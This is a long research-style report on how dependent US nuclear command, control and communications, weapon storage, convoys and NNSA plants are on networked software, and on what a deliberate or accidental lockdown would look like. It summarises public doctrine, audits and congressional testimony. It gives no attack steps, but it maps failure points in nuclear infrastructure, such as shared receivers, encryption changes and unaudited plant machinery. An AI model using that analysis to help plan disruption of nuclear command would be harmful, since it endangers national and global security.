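# Could a networked system lock down a country's nuclear forces? Command dependencies and safeguards

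## What would it mean to lock down nuclear forces remotely?

Locking down nuclear forces remotely would mean using a network to stop a state from using, moving or monitoring its own nuclear weapons, or from entering the sites that hold them. It would not involve stealing or firing the weapons. Whether anyone could do this depends on how much of a nuclear force's operation relies on connected computers, and on what people and other equipment could do without them. Most of the evidence concerns American forces because they are the best documented.

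### The forces, and the path of an order

Since the early 1960s, the United States has kept a "triad" of long-range nuclear forces: land-based missiles, missiles on submarines, and heavy bombers (Congressional Research Service, 2026). When the New START arms treaty was still in force, the land-based force consisted of 400 Minuteman III missiles with one warhead each, spread among 450 launchers (*U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces*). The Navy has fourteen Ohio-class submarines armed with Trident II missiles, and the Air Force flies B-52 and B-2 bombers (Cortino and Murphy, 2026, *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*). The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, estimated that the United States had about 1,770 deployed warheads in 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Russia’s Nuclear Weapons*).

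The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-72* (2020), the US military's doctrine for nuclear operations, describes a different strength for each of the three forces. Land-based missiles are the quickest to respond because they are constantly on alert. Submarines are the most likely to survive an attack because an enemy has trouble finding them at sea. Bombers are the only ones the president can call back. The doctrine also treats the triad as insurance against a technical problem in any one force. A lockdown would be a technical problem that somebody caused on purpose, and the triad would protect against it only if it stayed within one force.

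Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons. In *All the King's Weapons* (2025), Mackenzie Knight-Boyle, a researcher at the Federation of American Scientists, reconstructs the path of such an order from documents and interviews with former officials. In this account, the path begins with satellites that detect the heat of a missile's engines. Ground stations pass the data to the North American Aerospace Defense Command in Colorado, to US Strategic Command in Nebraska, which runs the nuclear forces, and to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Ground radars can detect the missile in mid-flight, roughly ten minutes after launch, which checks the satellite data by a different physical method. Duty officers judge how far to trust the warning and bring increasingly senior people into a conference, adding the president if the threat looks real.

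The president can then pick a prepared strike option, ask for a new one, or wait. He proves who he is with a code printed on a card. According to the Congressional Research Service's note on launch authority, a missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to arrive and one from a submarine near the US coast perhaps half that, and some analysts think the president would have less than ten minutes to decide if he wants to respond before the attack lands.

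Staff at the Pentagon command centre turn the decision into an emergency action message, which carries a nuclear order to the forces. The message is reportedly about 150 characters long and contains the chosen plan, the launch time, codes that prove the order is genuine, and codes that unlock the missiles and warheads. Knight-Boyle estimates that sending it takes about one minute.

Launch crews open a safe, take out a sealed card and compare its codes with those in the message. Five two-officer crews are responsible for each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, which they monitor and can launch from underground launch control centres. They enter the number of the plan into their computers and unlock the missiles, and a vote among the crews determines whether they launch. On a submarine, the captain and executive officer take a firing key from a safe, and the missiles would be ready about 15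 minutes after the order arrived.

### NC3 and the always/never requirement

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, covers the people, equipment and procedures behind this whole path. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. That count may be too narrow. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and that many non-nuclear networks and sensors also feed into the nuclear enterprise or could do so.

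The Pentagon gives NC3 five functions. The list stands in the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its public handbook, and Shanahan and Cortino and Murphy supply the definitions:

- Situation monitoring: collecting and assessing information about friendly and enemy forces and about events around the world.
- Planning: writing and revising plans for the use of nuclear weapons.
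- Decision-making: reviewing and consulting when leaders consider using or moving the weapons.
- Force direction: carrying out decisions to fire, stop, destroy or disable weapons.
- Force management: assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying the forces.

Launching is a small part of this list. Most of force management is daily upkeep. Without that upkeep, a state could still fire its missiles this week, but fewer would work each month. Force direction also includes deliberately making weapons unusable. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list internal warhead locks and disabling mechanisms among the protections against unauthorised use, so American weapons already contain parts designed to stop them from working.

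Those parts exist because of what specialists call the always/never requirement. Weapons must always work when the president properly orders their use, and must never work otherwise, whether by accident or through someone acting without authority. Cortino and Murphy call this a difficult balance between opposed outcomes. Each lock, code or second signature that prevents accidental or unauthorized use is one more thing that must work when the president orders the weapon's use, and if it fails, the safe result is an inert weapon.

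A lockdown would mostly violate the "always" requirement, that nuclear weapons work whenever their use is ordered. It gets much less attention than unauthorised launch, which violates the "never" requirement, that they are not used without authorisation. When Congress ordered an independent review of nuclear systems in its defence act for 2022, it asked for protection against cyber risks "that could lead to the unauthorized or inadvertent use of nuclear weapons", as quoted by the Congressional Research Service. US law also requires a yearly assessment of how well nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) would hold up under cyberattack, which is closer to the subject of lockdown.

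A safeguard against unauthorised launch can be useless against a lockdown. If the unlock codes really do travel inside the emergency action message, they protect well against a rogue crew, which would not have them without an order. But if the president gave a proper order and a network failure stopped the message, a loyal crew would not have the codes either and could not launch. The codes would do nothing to prevent that failure, and they would make it harder to work around, since a telephone call from a general whose voice the crew recognised would not contain them. Other safeguards, such as the rule that two authorised people must be present for any critical act, need the same scrutiny before they count as protection against a lockdown.

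### Four kinds of lockdown

"Locked out of its nuclear forces" could describe four quite different situations, and each of them changes with its duration.

The president's orders may not reach crews who are at their posts, or may arrive late or too garbled to authenticate. The Department of Defense already assumes that nuclear explosions in a war would disrupt some communication systems for minutes to hours. The harm depends on which force is waiting for the order. Land-based missiles survive a large attack only if they are launched before it lands, so half an hour without communication could permanently deprive the president of that option. The same interruption would only delay an order to a submarine on patrol. Lasting damage, such as ruined transmitters or receivers that must be replaced, would threaten the submarine's role as well, because a submarine that cannot receive orders will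 not deter adversaries for long.

In another case, the crew receives a valid order and sends the command, but the missiles do not respond. If the fault lies in the launch control centre, the loss may be brief, because the United States keeps an aircraft, the E-6B, that can launch Minuteman III missiles when the ground centres are out of action. A fault inside the missiles would be worse. One working radio can restore orders to many weapons at once, but damaged missiles have to be repaired one at a time, at silos scattered over a wide area, and the speed of repair would depend on the supply of parts and trained technicians.

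A state may also lose the ability to monitor or enter its nuclear sites. The weapons could be in perfect order, but staff have lost the readings that report a missile's condition, the alarms, or control of the doors. Guards can replace the sensors for a few hours, though this takes more people. If the loss continues, maintenance stops and commanders have to decide how far to trust weapons that nobody has inspected. This is the only kind of lockdown that also affects the "never" requirement, because a state that cannot monitor its weapons cannot be sure that nobody else has reached them.

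The remaining possibility is that weapons cannot be moved. Besides a truck or an aircraft, a move needs everything the Joint Chiefs of Staff require: trained people, certified tools, extra security, technical manuals, and storage at the destination that is separate from ordinary munitions. A fault in the systems that schedule or track these things could delay a shipment. A day's delay hardly matters in a quiet month, but it matters a great deal in a crisis if commanders want to disperse weapons or load them onto bombers. A stoppage of many months would keep weapons from reaching the workshops that maintain them, and the force would gradually shrink. Submarines at sea would be affected last because they already carry their missiles.

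One fault can cause several of these losses at once. For example, a broken link between a crew and a missile can cut off both the readings and the crew's means of command. In the first minutes, officers looking at a blank display may be unable to tell whether the fault will clear by itself or the damage will take months to repair, and they may have to advise the president before they know.

### Computerised, networked, connected to the internet

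Public discussion often confuses computerised, networked and internet-connected devices. A computerised device contains a processor and software, but may work alone, as a pocket calculator does. A networked device also exchanges data with other machines, perhaps only over a private cable or military radio link. An internet-connected device is a networked device with some path to the public internet, either direct or through other machines. A lockdown as defined here requires a network, but not necessarily the internet.

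The older American systems were computerised and in many cases networked, but they were isolated from the internet, and the Department of Defense credits that isolation for their "minimal vulnerability to cyber effects". It expects cyber risks to grow as new systems adopt internet protocols, the shared rules for addressing and passing on data. An organisation can use these protocols on a wholly private network, but they make military equipment more like civilian equipment, including in its weaknesses. NC3 also uses some commercial satellites, so a message can depend on a private company's equipment without ever crossing the public internet. Whether a system is "online" is therefore a separate question from how much protection it gets from an air gap, which is the absence of any connection to outside networks.

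### What the public record leaves out

The president's guidance on the use of nuclear weapons, the war plans and the codes are all classified, although the Pentagon has to give Congress an unclassified description of the guidance. Outsiders also have no detailed map of which systems connect to which, and they would need one to say confidently whether nuclear forces could be locked down remotely.

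The available sources are handbooks and doctrine, reports by congressional researchers and government auditors, accounts of incidents such as the failure that took 50 missiles off their network in 2010, and the recollections of former officers. Each has a weakness. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Matters 2020 Handbook* (2020) carries a notice that it is "neither authoritative nor directive". The Congressional Research Service draws on audits of NC3 programmes mainly for cost and schedule, which reveal little about how the equipment would behave under attack. Former officers know the procedures at first hand, but only as they were when those officers served. Descriptions of the emergency action message's length and contents, and of the card with the president's code, are therefore qualified with "reportedly".

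Accounts also change as writers repeat them. According to the Pentagon's handbook, one E-4B, the aircraft that serves as a flying command post, is always ready to take off within minutes. Cortino and Murphy cite the same handbook but write that at least one is always in the air. The handbook's version, which Knight-Boyle also gives, is safer to rely on. The difference matters when assessing what would survive the first minutes of a failure.

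Official assurances are hard to check from outside. In 2020 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote of the NC3 architecture, "There are no gaps or seams that adversaries could exploit." The handbook of the same year predicted that modernisation would bring new cyber vulnerabilities. Both statements can be true, since the first concerns the existing system and the second its successor, but a reader without a security clearance cannot check either. Even less information is available about other countries. Shanahan believes the line between nuclear and ordinary military networks is even more blurred in some of them than in the United States. For Russia, even the number of deployed warheads, about 1,718 in 2025, is an outside estimate.

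## Which command and communication functions depend on networked software?

Almost every stage of a nuclear order, from the first sighting of a missile to the receiver in front of a launch crew, depends on computers that exchange data. Depending on the stage, a failure would slow the president down, leave the president less informed, or stop the order. Official documents explain the purpose of each part but rarely the effects of its failure, so outsiders mostly have to infer those effects from the purpose.

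### Detecting and assessing an attack

The United States began deploying its current warning satellites, the Space-Based Infrared System, in 2011 to replace a series from the 1970s. The Congressional Research Service describes the system as satellites and ground stations together, and it needs both to give warning. The satellites only measure heat. Software on the ground has to distinguish a rocket engine from a wildfire, estimate where the missile is going and send the result to the people who need it. If that software or the link to it failed, the satellites could still be working but no warning from them would get through. The first warning would then come from radars, after about a third of a Russian missile's flight.

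According to Cortino and Murphy, the main warning radars are in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom. These radars steer their beams electronically instead of turning a dish, so a radar cannot aim its beam if its computers fail. Losing one radar would leave a gap in coverage in one direction. Some of the radars also serve missile defence, so their data links presumably reach beyond the nuclear forces.

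Software in the Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system combines data from these satellites, radars and nuclear-explosion detectors so that officers can judge whether an attack on the United States or its allies is under way. Checking satellite data against radar data is called "dual phenomenology". The system is probably the most connected part of the warning network, because it takes in data from all the sensors and sends its results to the leaders.

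If the software that combines sensor data stopped, the sensors would still work. Staff at each site could report separately, but somebody would have to compare the reports by hand in the few minutes available. It would be worse if the software kept running and gave a wrong answer. Using two kinds of sensor protects well against an error in one of them, but much less against an error in the program that combines their data.

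The president could still order a launch if the warning system were lost, so the loss would not lock down any weapon. But it could have nearly the same effect on the land-based missiles, because no one would know to launch them before an attack arrived.

### Consulting, planning and writing the order

The leaders' conference runs partly over military satellites. In *FY27 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities*, Gebara (2026), the general responsible for nuclear matters on the Air Force staff, told Congress that the newest of these satellites give leaders more capacity for conferencing. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, once reviewed a conferencing programme named "Presidential and National Voice Conferencing", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO: Nuclear Control Modernization Deficiencies Remain*.

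A command post also needs a terminal that can communicate with the satellites, and the two are not always deployed at the same time. In February 2024, the head of US Strategic Command said the satellites were fully deployed while the command posts' terminals were only "nearing fully-fielded status", according to the Congressional Research Service.

The president does not need the conference's consent, so if it lost some participants, he would lose their advice but could still give an order. However, the order could not be sent unless he reached at least one command post that can turn his decision into a message.

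War planning also depends on software, because planners have to match targets, weapons, routes and timing across all three forces. In *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces*, Davis (2026), who commands the Air Force's missiles and bombers, described an upgrade called the Strategic Mission Planning and Execution System. It merges several older planning systems into one tool that planners share in real time, and it carries communications for senior leaders.

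If this software failed in a crisis, the president would presumably still have the options that planners had already prepared, but would lose the chance to ask for a new one. A long failure would do more damage, because plans go out of date as targets move and forces change. The merger also makes a lockdown more of a concern, because a fault that would once have stayed in one of the older systems could now reach every planner who uses the shared tool.

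The Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Command's Global Operations Center in Nebraska are the two fixed command centres that can send emergency action messages. Cortino and Murphy say the Nebraska centre provides these messages to silos, bombers and submarines. Public sources contain almost nothing about the software involved. At a minimum, it has to format the order, attach the right codes, encrypt the text and pass it to the transmitters.

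If one centre lost this ability, the other could take over, and command aircraft provide a further route. The centres could also send a message containing an error. A crew that could not authenticate the message would be right to ignore it, so the effect would be the same as sending no message.

### Carrying the message and receiving it

The message then travels over several kinds of links. Cortino and Murphy list secure telephone lines, undersea cables, aircraft and satellites, and add that some links are simple phone lines while others are highly classified. Very low frequency radio is also used. Its extremely long waves travel great distances and reach some way below the sea's surface. They carry data too slowly for a video conference, but they work well for a short emergency action message.

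The most capable satellites in this network are the Advanced Extremely High Frequency (AEHF) satellites, which the military has hardened against attack. They depend on software on board, in the ground stations that control them and in every terminal. A fault that affected all the satellites would interrupt both the leaders' conference and one of the routes for the order. Cables and radio would still be available, though they may have their own weaknesses.

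Each crew needs a working receiver to get its orders. The launch control centres use equipment from the Minuteman Minimum Essential Emergency Communications Network Program. Davis told the Senate that the Air Force had finished upgrading this equipment and was planning a replacement that can use future satellites. The Air Force is also giving B-52 crews new equipment to receive messages from beyond the horizon. Submarines can receive their orders through the E-6B, a relay aircraft.

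A faulty receiver can keep a message from reaching a crew even when every earlier step works. Crews who do the same job tend to use the same model, so a design error could stop many posts from receiving a message while the command centres believed it had gone out. The sender and receiver also need matching encryption standards and keys. Davis mentions a new very low frequency receiver that works with new cryptographic standards. During such a change, a receiver that nobody had updated could not read a message sent only in the new form. The Air Force surely plans for this, but a badly managed upgrade could cut off a crew without any attacker.

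An order can therefore stop at four points: between the president and the command posts, at the centres that write the message, during transmission, and at the receiver. The other functions mainly affect how well and how quickly the president decides. The table's last column gives the likely effect of losing each function if nothing else replaced it.

| Function | What it depends on | Likely effect of loss |
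|---|---|---|
| Warning satellites | Sensors, ground software and the links between them | First warning comes from radar, about ten minutes after launch |
| Warning radars | Software that steers beams and tracks objects; data links partly shared with missile defence | Gaps in coverage and no second physical check on the satellites |
| Fusion and assessment | Data from all sensors; links to command centres | Staff compare reports by hand and leaders have less time |
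| Leaders' conference | Secure voice links, satellites and terminals | Less advice; no order at all if the president can reach no command post |
| War planning | Planning software and current data on targets and forces | Prepared options remain but go out of date; no new ones |
| Preparing and sending the emergency action message | Message software, codes and encryption at command centres | No valid order leaves |
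| Data transport | Cables, telephone lines, radio and satellites, some of them commercial | Order arrives late or not at all |
| Receipt by crews | Receivers with matching encryption | Crew cannot act, although every earlier stage has worked |

### How many systems there are, and why it matters

The estimate of 250 systems is less well supported than its frequent use suggests. In a note, the Congressional Research Service presents it as what "some estimate" but does not say who. Cortino and Murphy write of "over 250 individual components" but cite an earlier edition of the same note, so theirs is not an independent count.

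The latest official figure is much lower. In April 2026 Gebara told Congress that the NC3 network has "over 150 systems" and that the Department of the Air Force, which includes the Space Force, manages about 75% of them. Three quarters of 150 is about 113, which agrees with Shanahan's statement that the Air Force owns more than 100, whereas three quarters of 250 would be nearly 190.

The numbers most likely differ because people count differently. One list might count a radio terminal as a single system, while another might count it once for each kind of aircraft that carries it. Nobody outside the government can settle the question without a public list. Gebara's number is better for counting systems that an office manages and pays for, and 250 is best treated as a rough count of parts.

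Specialists often call the US nuclear command network a "patchwork" because different military services built and maintained most of its parts separately, and nobody designed it as a whole. Cortino and Murphy trace it to a line of 57 radar stations around the Arctic Circle, which the United States and Canada completed in 1957 to detect Soviet bombers. Around the same time, the Air Force's SAGE system used one of the first computer networks to link warning sites to the centres that controlled fighters and anti-aircraft missiles. The Soviet Union then built missiles that the Arctic radars could not detect, so the Air Force added new radars by 1961 and warning satellites in the 1970s. The last big upgrade came in the 1980s.

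A patchwork is hard to defend because its parts differ in age, supplier and owner, so no single repair or update protects them all. Defenders also have to understand how the parts connect, and one office may know its own system well without knowing what happens to the data after it leaves that system. For decades no single commander was responsible for the whole. The Pentagon gave that job to the head of Strategic Command in 2018, but the services still buy and run the equipment.

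The same variety makes the network hard to disable as a whole. A flaw in a modern satellite terminal is unlikely to exist in a radio from the 1980s, so an attacker would have to understand many unrelated machines to stop every route. Some of the oldest machines also have few connections an attacker could use.

A network's reliability depends more on how its systems are arranged than on how many it has. Suppose a message has to pass through ten devices in a row, each of which works 99% of the time. It will arrive about 90% of the time, and less often if more devices are added to the chain. If the message is sent over three such chains that fail independently, all three will fail only about once in a thousand attempts. These figures are invented, but they show why a network of 250 systems could be either fragile or very robust.

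The calculation assumes that the three chains are independent, which is hard to check. If all three end in the same model of receiver or rely on the same encryption keys, one fault can break them together, and the calculation no longer holds. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Outsiders who count the routes an order might take still cannot see which equipment those routes share.

### What modernisation changes

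The United States is now replacing much of this network. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that maintaining and modernising NC3 would cost $154 billion over ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service. Much of the new equipment uses internet-like digital networks, and Cortino and Murphy warn that these may not have been tested for every kind of wartime damage.

Digital networks can send a message around a broken link, and their operators can watch for intruders, which is difficult on old telephone circuits. The Air Force is also developing a digital network that does not depend on satellites, which would add another route for messages. But many devices on a digital network share software and receive updates from the same place, so a faulty update can reach every device that installs it, while a fault in an old circuit usually affects only that circuit.

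The published dates for the new systems deserve caution, because many of them have slipped.

The Space Force is building a new series of warning satellites, Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared, to replace the present ones. Cortino and Murphy give 2026 for the first launch into geosynchronous orbit, where a satellite stays above the same part of the Earth. That date was already later than planned when the trade press reported it in June 2025. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) gives launch dates of September 2028 and September 2030 for the two satellites that will watch the far north. The pair should reach full capability in 2032, and as of July 2026 the programme said it was on schedule.

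**Communications satellites.** The first AEHF satellite launched in 2010, but Gebara reports that the Pentagon switched from the 1980s Milstar satellites only in 2025. The Space Force is already developing the next series, Evolved Strategic SATCOM, but neither Gebara nor the Congressional Research Service gives a launch date.

The E-4C will replace the E-4B flying command post. The contractor has bought five aircraft and began testing in August 2025. Gebara gave Congress no delivery date, but Cortino and Murphy expect the aircraft to enter service in the mid to late 2030s. The Air Force has only four E-4Bs and struggles to keep enough of them available. Davis says it has looked for spare parts in a retired NASA 747.

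Replacing the E-6B is more complicated because the aircraft does two jobs. The Navy's new E-130J will take over only one of them, relaying orders to submarines. Cortino and Murphy expect it in the late 2020s, which looks optimistic. GAO found that the production decision had slipped by about a year since its 2024 report, as contractors tried to make the equipment light enough for the aircraft. The Navy is extending the E-6B's life to the 2038 financial year. The other job, serving as an airborne command post that can launch land-based missiles, went to the Air Force in November 2025, and planning for that replacement has only begun.

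The Sentinel missile is the largest change for the land-based force, since the Air Force will replace the silos, launch control centres and communications along with the missile. Gebara and GAO both report that the first replacements will come in the early 2030s. Cortino and Murphy's date of 2029 is out of date and very hard to believe, because the Air Force now plans the first test launch from a silo for the third quarter of the 2030 financial year.

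GAO's *National Security Snapshot* (2026) explains that the Pentagon withdrew its approval for Sentinel's full development after costs rose too far, and that officials hope to regain it in December 2026. Software is one of the programme's main difficulties. The snapshot calls Sentinel "software-intensive", in a passage quoted in Defense Daily's *Sentinel Software Development “Slower Than Anticipated,” GAO Says*. In its July assessment, GAO reported that programmers had completed about 18% of the code and that this amount had hardly changed since late 2024, because the team had turned to defining what the software must do. More code than expected will also need nuclear certification, the government's check that a component is safe to use with a nuclear weapon.

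Sentinel had no approved cybersecurity strategy. The programme intends to update its strategy when it returns to full development. Because the launch control centre's design is unfinished, engineers can still build protections into it, which is much cheaper than adding them later.

One protection under consideration is "zero trust", a way of building networks in which each user and device must keep proving its identity, even inside the network. The satellites for the far north will not have it because the programme fixed their requirements before the Pentagon set that standard. Their managers say that strict access controls, constant monitoring and separation between parts of the network will give similar protection. Even if they are right, a satellite due for launch in 2030 will rely on security choices made about a decade earlier.

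The Minuteman III has to stay in service until Sentinel arrives, and the Air Force will operate both for some years. Davis says that Minuteman missiles are ready 98% of the time, but he also counts 410 ageing problems that could affect their availability. Having two types of missile makes one fault less likely to stop the whole force. However, staff will have to maintain two sets of software, and any equipment that must work with both missiles, such as the new launch equipment for the airborne command post, will connect them.

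### Commercial and shared infrastructure

Nuclear forces share this network, including the AEHF satellites, with conventional forces. The Congressional Research Service reports that defence officials have discussed integrating nuclear and conventional command systems further. Cortino and Murphy write that the network already uses government and commercial infrastructure, and that the Pentagon wants to use more commercial systems.

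The case for sharing is strong because commercial companies can build and launch quickly, and each additional satellite or cable gives a message another possible route. The Air Force's former head of space acquisition described the next warning satellites as a "bridge" to a larger number of satellites in lower orbits. A large group would be much harder for an enemy to shoot down than a few big satellites.

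Having many satellites protects against missiles, but it helps less against a lockdown through a network. If a hundred satellites run the same software and take commands from the same ground stations, a software fault could affect all of them as easily as it could affect a fleet of five. Different designs and separate control protect against a shared fault.

Sharing commercial links also means that the military no longer controls everything its messages depend on. A company has other customers, hires its own staff and decides when to update its equipment. The Pentagon can set conditions in a contract and avoid relying on any one company for an essential message. Public sources don't show which nuclear messages travel over commercial links, or whether another route is always ready, so a commercial failure might delay only routine data or might have more serious effects.

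A lockdown could also happen by accident. Because conventional and nuclear forces share some satellites, a country that interfered with one to hamper American ships or aircraft could unintentionally weaken the nuclear network. US officials have said that an attack on NC3 would be highly escalatory, but the attacker might not know it had made one.

### What auditors have examined

The most relevant audit is still under way, as far as the public record shows. On 12 January 2026, the Pentagon's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, announced an audit of NC3 cybersecurity. Its purpose, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Project Announcement* (2026), is to assess how effectively the department has reduced cyber risks in "high-risk" NC3 systems. The notice does not name those systems, and the purpose may change during the work. In early September 2026, the notice's page still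 showed only the announcement.

In June 2025 the DoD Office of Inspector General completed its *Evaluation of DoD's Ability to Maintain Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (2025), which examined whether the Pentagon could keep command of those forces after a nuclear attack. According to its entry, the report is classified and no redacted version exists. Congress and the military can act on the report, but the public learns only that the evaluation took place.

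The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Cyber Vulnerabilities Impacting Department of the Air Force* (May 2026) examined the Air Force's progress in fixing weaknesses that earlier assessments had found in its critical infrastructure. Congress had ordered those assessments in its defence act for the 2017 financial year. The audit is not specifically about NC3, but the Air Force manages most NC3 systems, and they need buildings, power and networks. It also shows that years can pass between finding a weakness and fixing it.

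GAO's public work deals mostly with cost, schedule and management. It can show whether a programme has a cybersecurity strategy or has planned a test, but the presence or absence of a document does not prove how secure a system is. Tests are better evidence of that. The satellites for the far north have two cybersecurity assessments planned for 2026, one of which uses realistic attack techniques. The E-130J programme plans two reviews of how well the aircraft would withstand a cyberattack, each before a major design decision.

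Testers in older trials routinely found serious cyber weaknesses in weapons under development, sometimes with fairly simple tools, according to a summary of a GAO review by HSToday, a security news site. Programme officials had believed their systems were secure and dismissed some of the results as unrealistic. The review covered weapons in general, so it cannot show that NC3 has the same faults, and the older nuclear systems are more isolated than most. The findings are more relevant to Sentinel and the E-130J, which are still in development and will depend far more on software than the equipment they replace.

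## What do storage sites, weapon convoys and weapons plants depend on?

Nuclear weapons also need guarded storage, transport and factories, whose computers play no part in sending the president's orders. A fault in those computers would rarely stop a launch, but it could keep technicians away from weapons, hold trucks at the gate or halt the production of spare parts.

The US military has custody of a nuclear weapon for most of its life, according to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's public handbook. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a largely independent agency inside the Department of Energy, designs, builds and dismantles the weapons, and drives them to and from the military. Contractors run the NNSA's eight laboratories and production sites.

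### Alarms, doors and power at weapon sites

The Pentagon's security standard requires guards to keep unauthorised people away from nuclear weapons and, if that fails, to do whatever is necessary to regain control at once. Guards detect intruders by checking people at entrances, patrolling and keeping watch, with sensors to support them. If the sensors fail, guards get less warning, but they can still see an intruder if they are close enough.

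Storage areas on bases usually have people on site, but missile silos normally have nobody, so the Air Force relies on alarms to learn that someone has entered one. When the alarms stop reporting, as they did at 50 silos in 2010, only people at the silo can confirm that it is secure. Watching dozens of silos around the clock would take guards away from escorting maintenance crews, which is one reason a long loss of alarms also delays maintenance.

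Only people who have passed a reliability screening programme may go near a weapon without an escort. If the computers that check their identity failed, guards could presumably compare faces and papers with a printed list. A powered lock is a harder problem, because its designers have to choose whether it opens or stays shut when it loses power or data. The security standard for nuclear weapons favours staying shut, but that also keeps out technicians who came to service the weapon. They would need some mechanical way in, and the Pentagon has good reason not to publish how long that takes.

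A power cut would not make a weapon more likely to explode. The Department of Defense explains in its handbook that weapon safety relies mostly on passive features and has to hold with or without human help. Warheads also tolerate a wide range of conditions. The handbook gives temperatures from minus 180 to plus 155 degrees Fahrenheit (about minus 118 to plus 68 degrees Celsius) as an example of a normal environment. A broken cooling system would probably harm the electronics around a warhead, and the people working underground, well before it harmed the warhead.

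Missile sites have backup generators and batteries, so losing the public electricity grid would not shut them down immediately. In a long outage, they would depend on fuel deliveries and repair crews. Generators would not help if the software controlling ventilation or pumps were at fault. Staff would then have to run the equipment by hand, where it has manual controls.

### How warheads travel

NNSA moves weapons on public highways in convoys of specially built tractor-trailers, with armed federal agents in escort vehicles. According to NNSA, a control centre in New Mexico tracks the location and status of every convoy and stays in contact with it day and night. NNSA's transport office has three command centres in all. *Nuclear Weapons on a Highway Near You*, an article in *Mother Jones*, reports that the convoys have redundant communications systems, so one broken link should not cut them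 off.

The agency's lead recruiter says in FreightWaves' *What's it like hauling nuclear weapons across the country?* that each vehicle carries several agents, who share the driving, communications and security. A convoy can therefore protect its cargo for some time without instructions from the control centre.

Outsiders can only infer how a convoy and its control centre would respond to a loss of contact. The closest published guide is the procedure for bad weather. According to NNSA's *Office of Secure Transportation*, convoys try to avoid bad weather, and those that run into it can take secure shelter at facilities planners identified beforehand. A convoy that lost contact would presumably try its other equipment first and might then head for a shelter. The control centre could use its directory of contacts to call on nearby emergency services. It would also have good reason to hold back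 other convoys until it could track them again.

A failure at the control centre would therefore mainly delay shipments. A long failure would matter more, because the agency has a limited number of trucks and agents to clear the backlog. The Department of Energy has asked Congress for $587 million for secure transport in the 2027 financial year, up from about $449 million in 2026. The totals do not show how much of the increase would go to communications.

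NNSA is responsible for transporting warheads only as far as their military destination. The Air Force then moves them between its bases and silos with its own crews and guards. Whoever has custody must keep control of the weapon at all times, so an Air Force convoy that lost its radio would still have to guard its load. These trips are mostly shorter than NNSA's, so help should be closer. It is unclear from the sparse official descriptions whether the convoys use the same communications as the guards at the silos. If they do, one failure could leave the Air Force unable to hear from either group.

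Britain also moves its warheads by road. Its Ministry of Defence runs the convoys, so a civilian agency doesn't have to hand the warheads over to the military, as happens in the United States. The warheads travel between the factory that maintains them and the base that supplies the submarines. All British nuclear weapons are for submarines, so a long halt to the convoys would eventually affect the country's whole force.

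### Office computers, plant machinery and weapon electronics

NNSA's computers fall into three categories with very different risks. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022) compared them on six basic management practices: assigning responsibility, setting a risk strategy, maintaining policies, assessing risks, identifying protections that several systems can share, and monitoring continuously.

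| Category | What it covers | Practices NNSA had fully in place in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Office IT | General computing, weapon design and simulation | Four of six |
| Operational technology | Machine tools, test equipment and building controls | None of six |
| Weapons IT | Electronics inside warheads and bombs | One of six |

The last category leaves out the missiles and other delivery equipment that the Pentagon supplies. GAO's findings therefore cover the warhead and the plants that make it, but not the launch equipment or the command network.

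Operational technology was in the worst state. NNSA was managing it under rules for office computers, although industrial machines often lack passwords, encryption and error logs, and control engineers, rather than IT staff, often run them. Officials estimated that the sites had more than 200,000 pieces of this equipment, about 46,000 of them at the Kansas City plant alone. An effort to improve security began in 2018, but three years later officials said it was still in its "inception" phase and short of resources. In March 2022 the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation, concluded that NNSA did not appear to have a common approach to securing this equipment across its sites.

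GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2023) followed up on how NNSA was counting and checking its systems. NNSA had asked each site to identify the capability that mattered most to its mission. At Y-12, a plant in Tennessee, this was the equipment for making and certifying weapon materials and components. Most sites then chose one system or component to study, which could take up to a year. By May 2023, only the Nevada site had assessed every system behind its most critical capability and identified ways to reduce the risks. Los Alamos and Y-12 had finished studies of selected equipment, but those studies did not include remedies.

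No agency could work through 200,000 machines at that pace. Starting with the most important ones was sensible, but it left NNSA unable to tell how many others had the same weaknesses.

The electronics inside weapons are a smaller problem for now. Most current designs date from the Cold War and contain little digital technology, and NNSA's early reviews of older types, such as the W78 warhead, found little at risk. Newer parts contain computers. The B61-12 bomb, for example, has a control unit that manages information and detonation. Weapons due to enter the stockpile after 2030 may contain more of them. In May 2023 NNSA had detailed information on every component in its weapons, but it still had no formal definition of weapons IT, no inventory of it and no realistic model of the threats to it.

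NNSA already treats something very close to a lockdown as a threat. Its rules on sabotage, issued in January 2022, cover unauthorised acts that could lead to "denial of authorized use" or make a weapon less reliable. It asked Congress for $48.9 million for this work in the 2023 financial year. The work covers design, production and testing as well as the weapons themselves.

GAO made nine recommendations in September 2022, and NNSA accepted them all. NNSA had not fully carried out any of them by May 2023, but by July 2026 GAO listed all nine as implemented. NNSA wrote a cyber strategy for weapons in September 2023, prepared a funding case for operational technology in February 2024, and extended its basic security rules to all its types of computers in September 2024.

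That is real progress, but some of the recommendations required little. On operational technology, GAO asked NNSA to identify the resources it needed to put the basic practices in place. NNSA could satisfy that recommendation by making a case for funding, without securing or counting any machines. GAO's list does not show how many machines the sites have examined since 2023.

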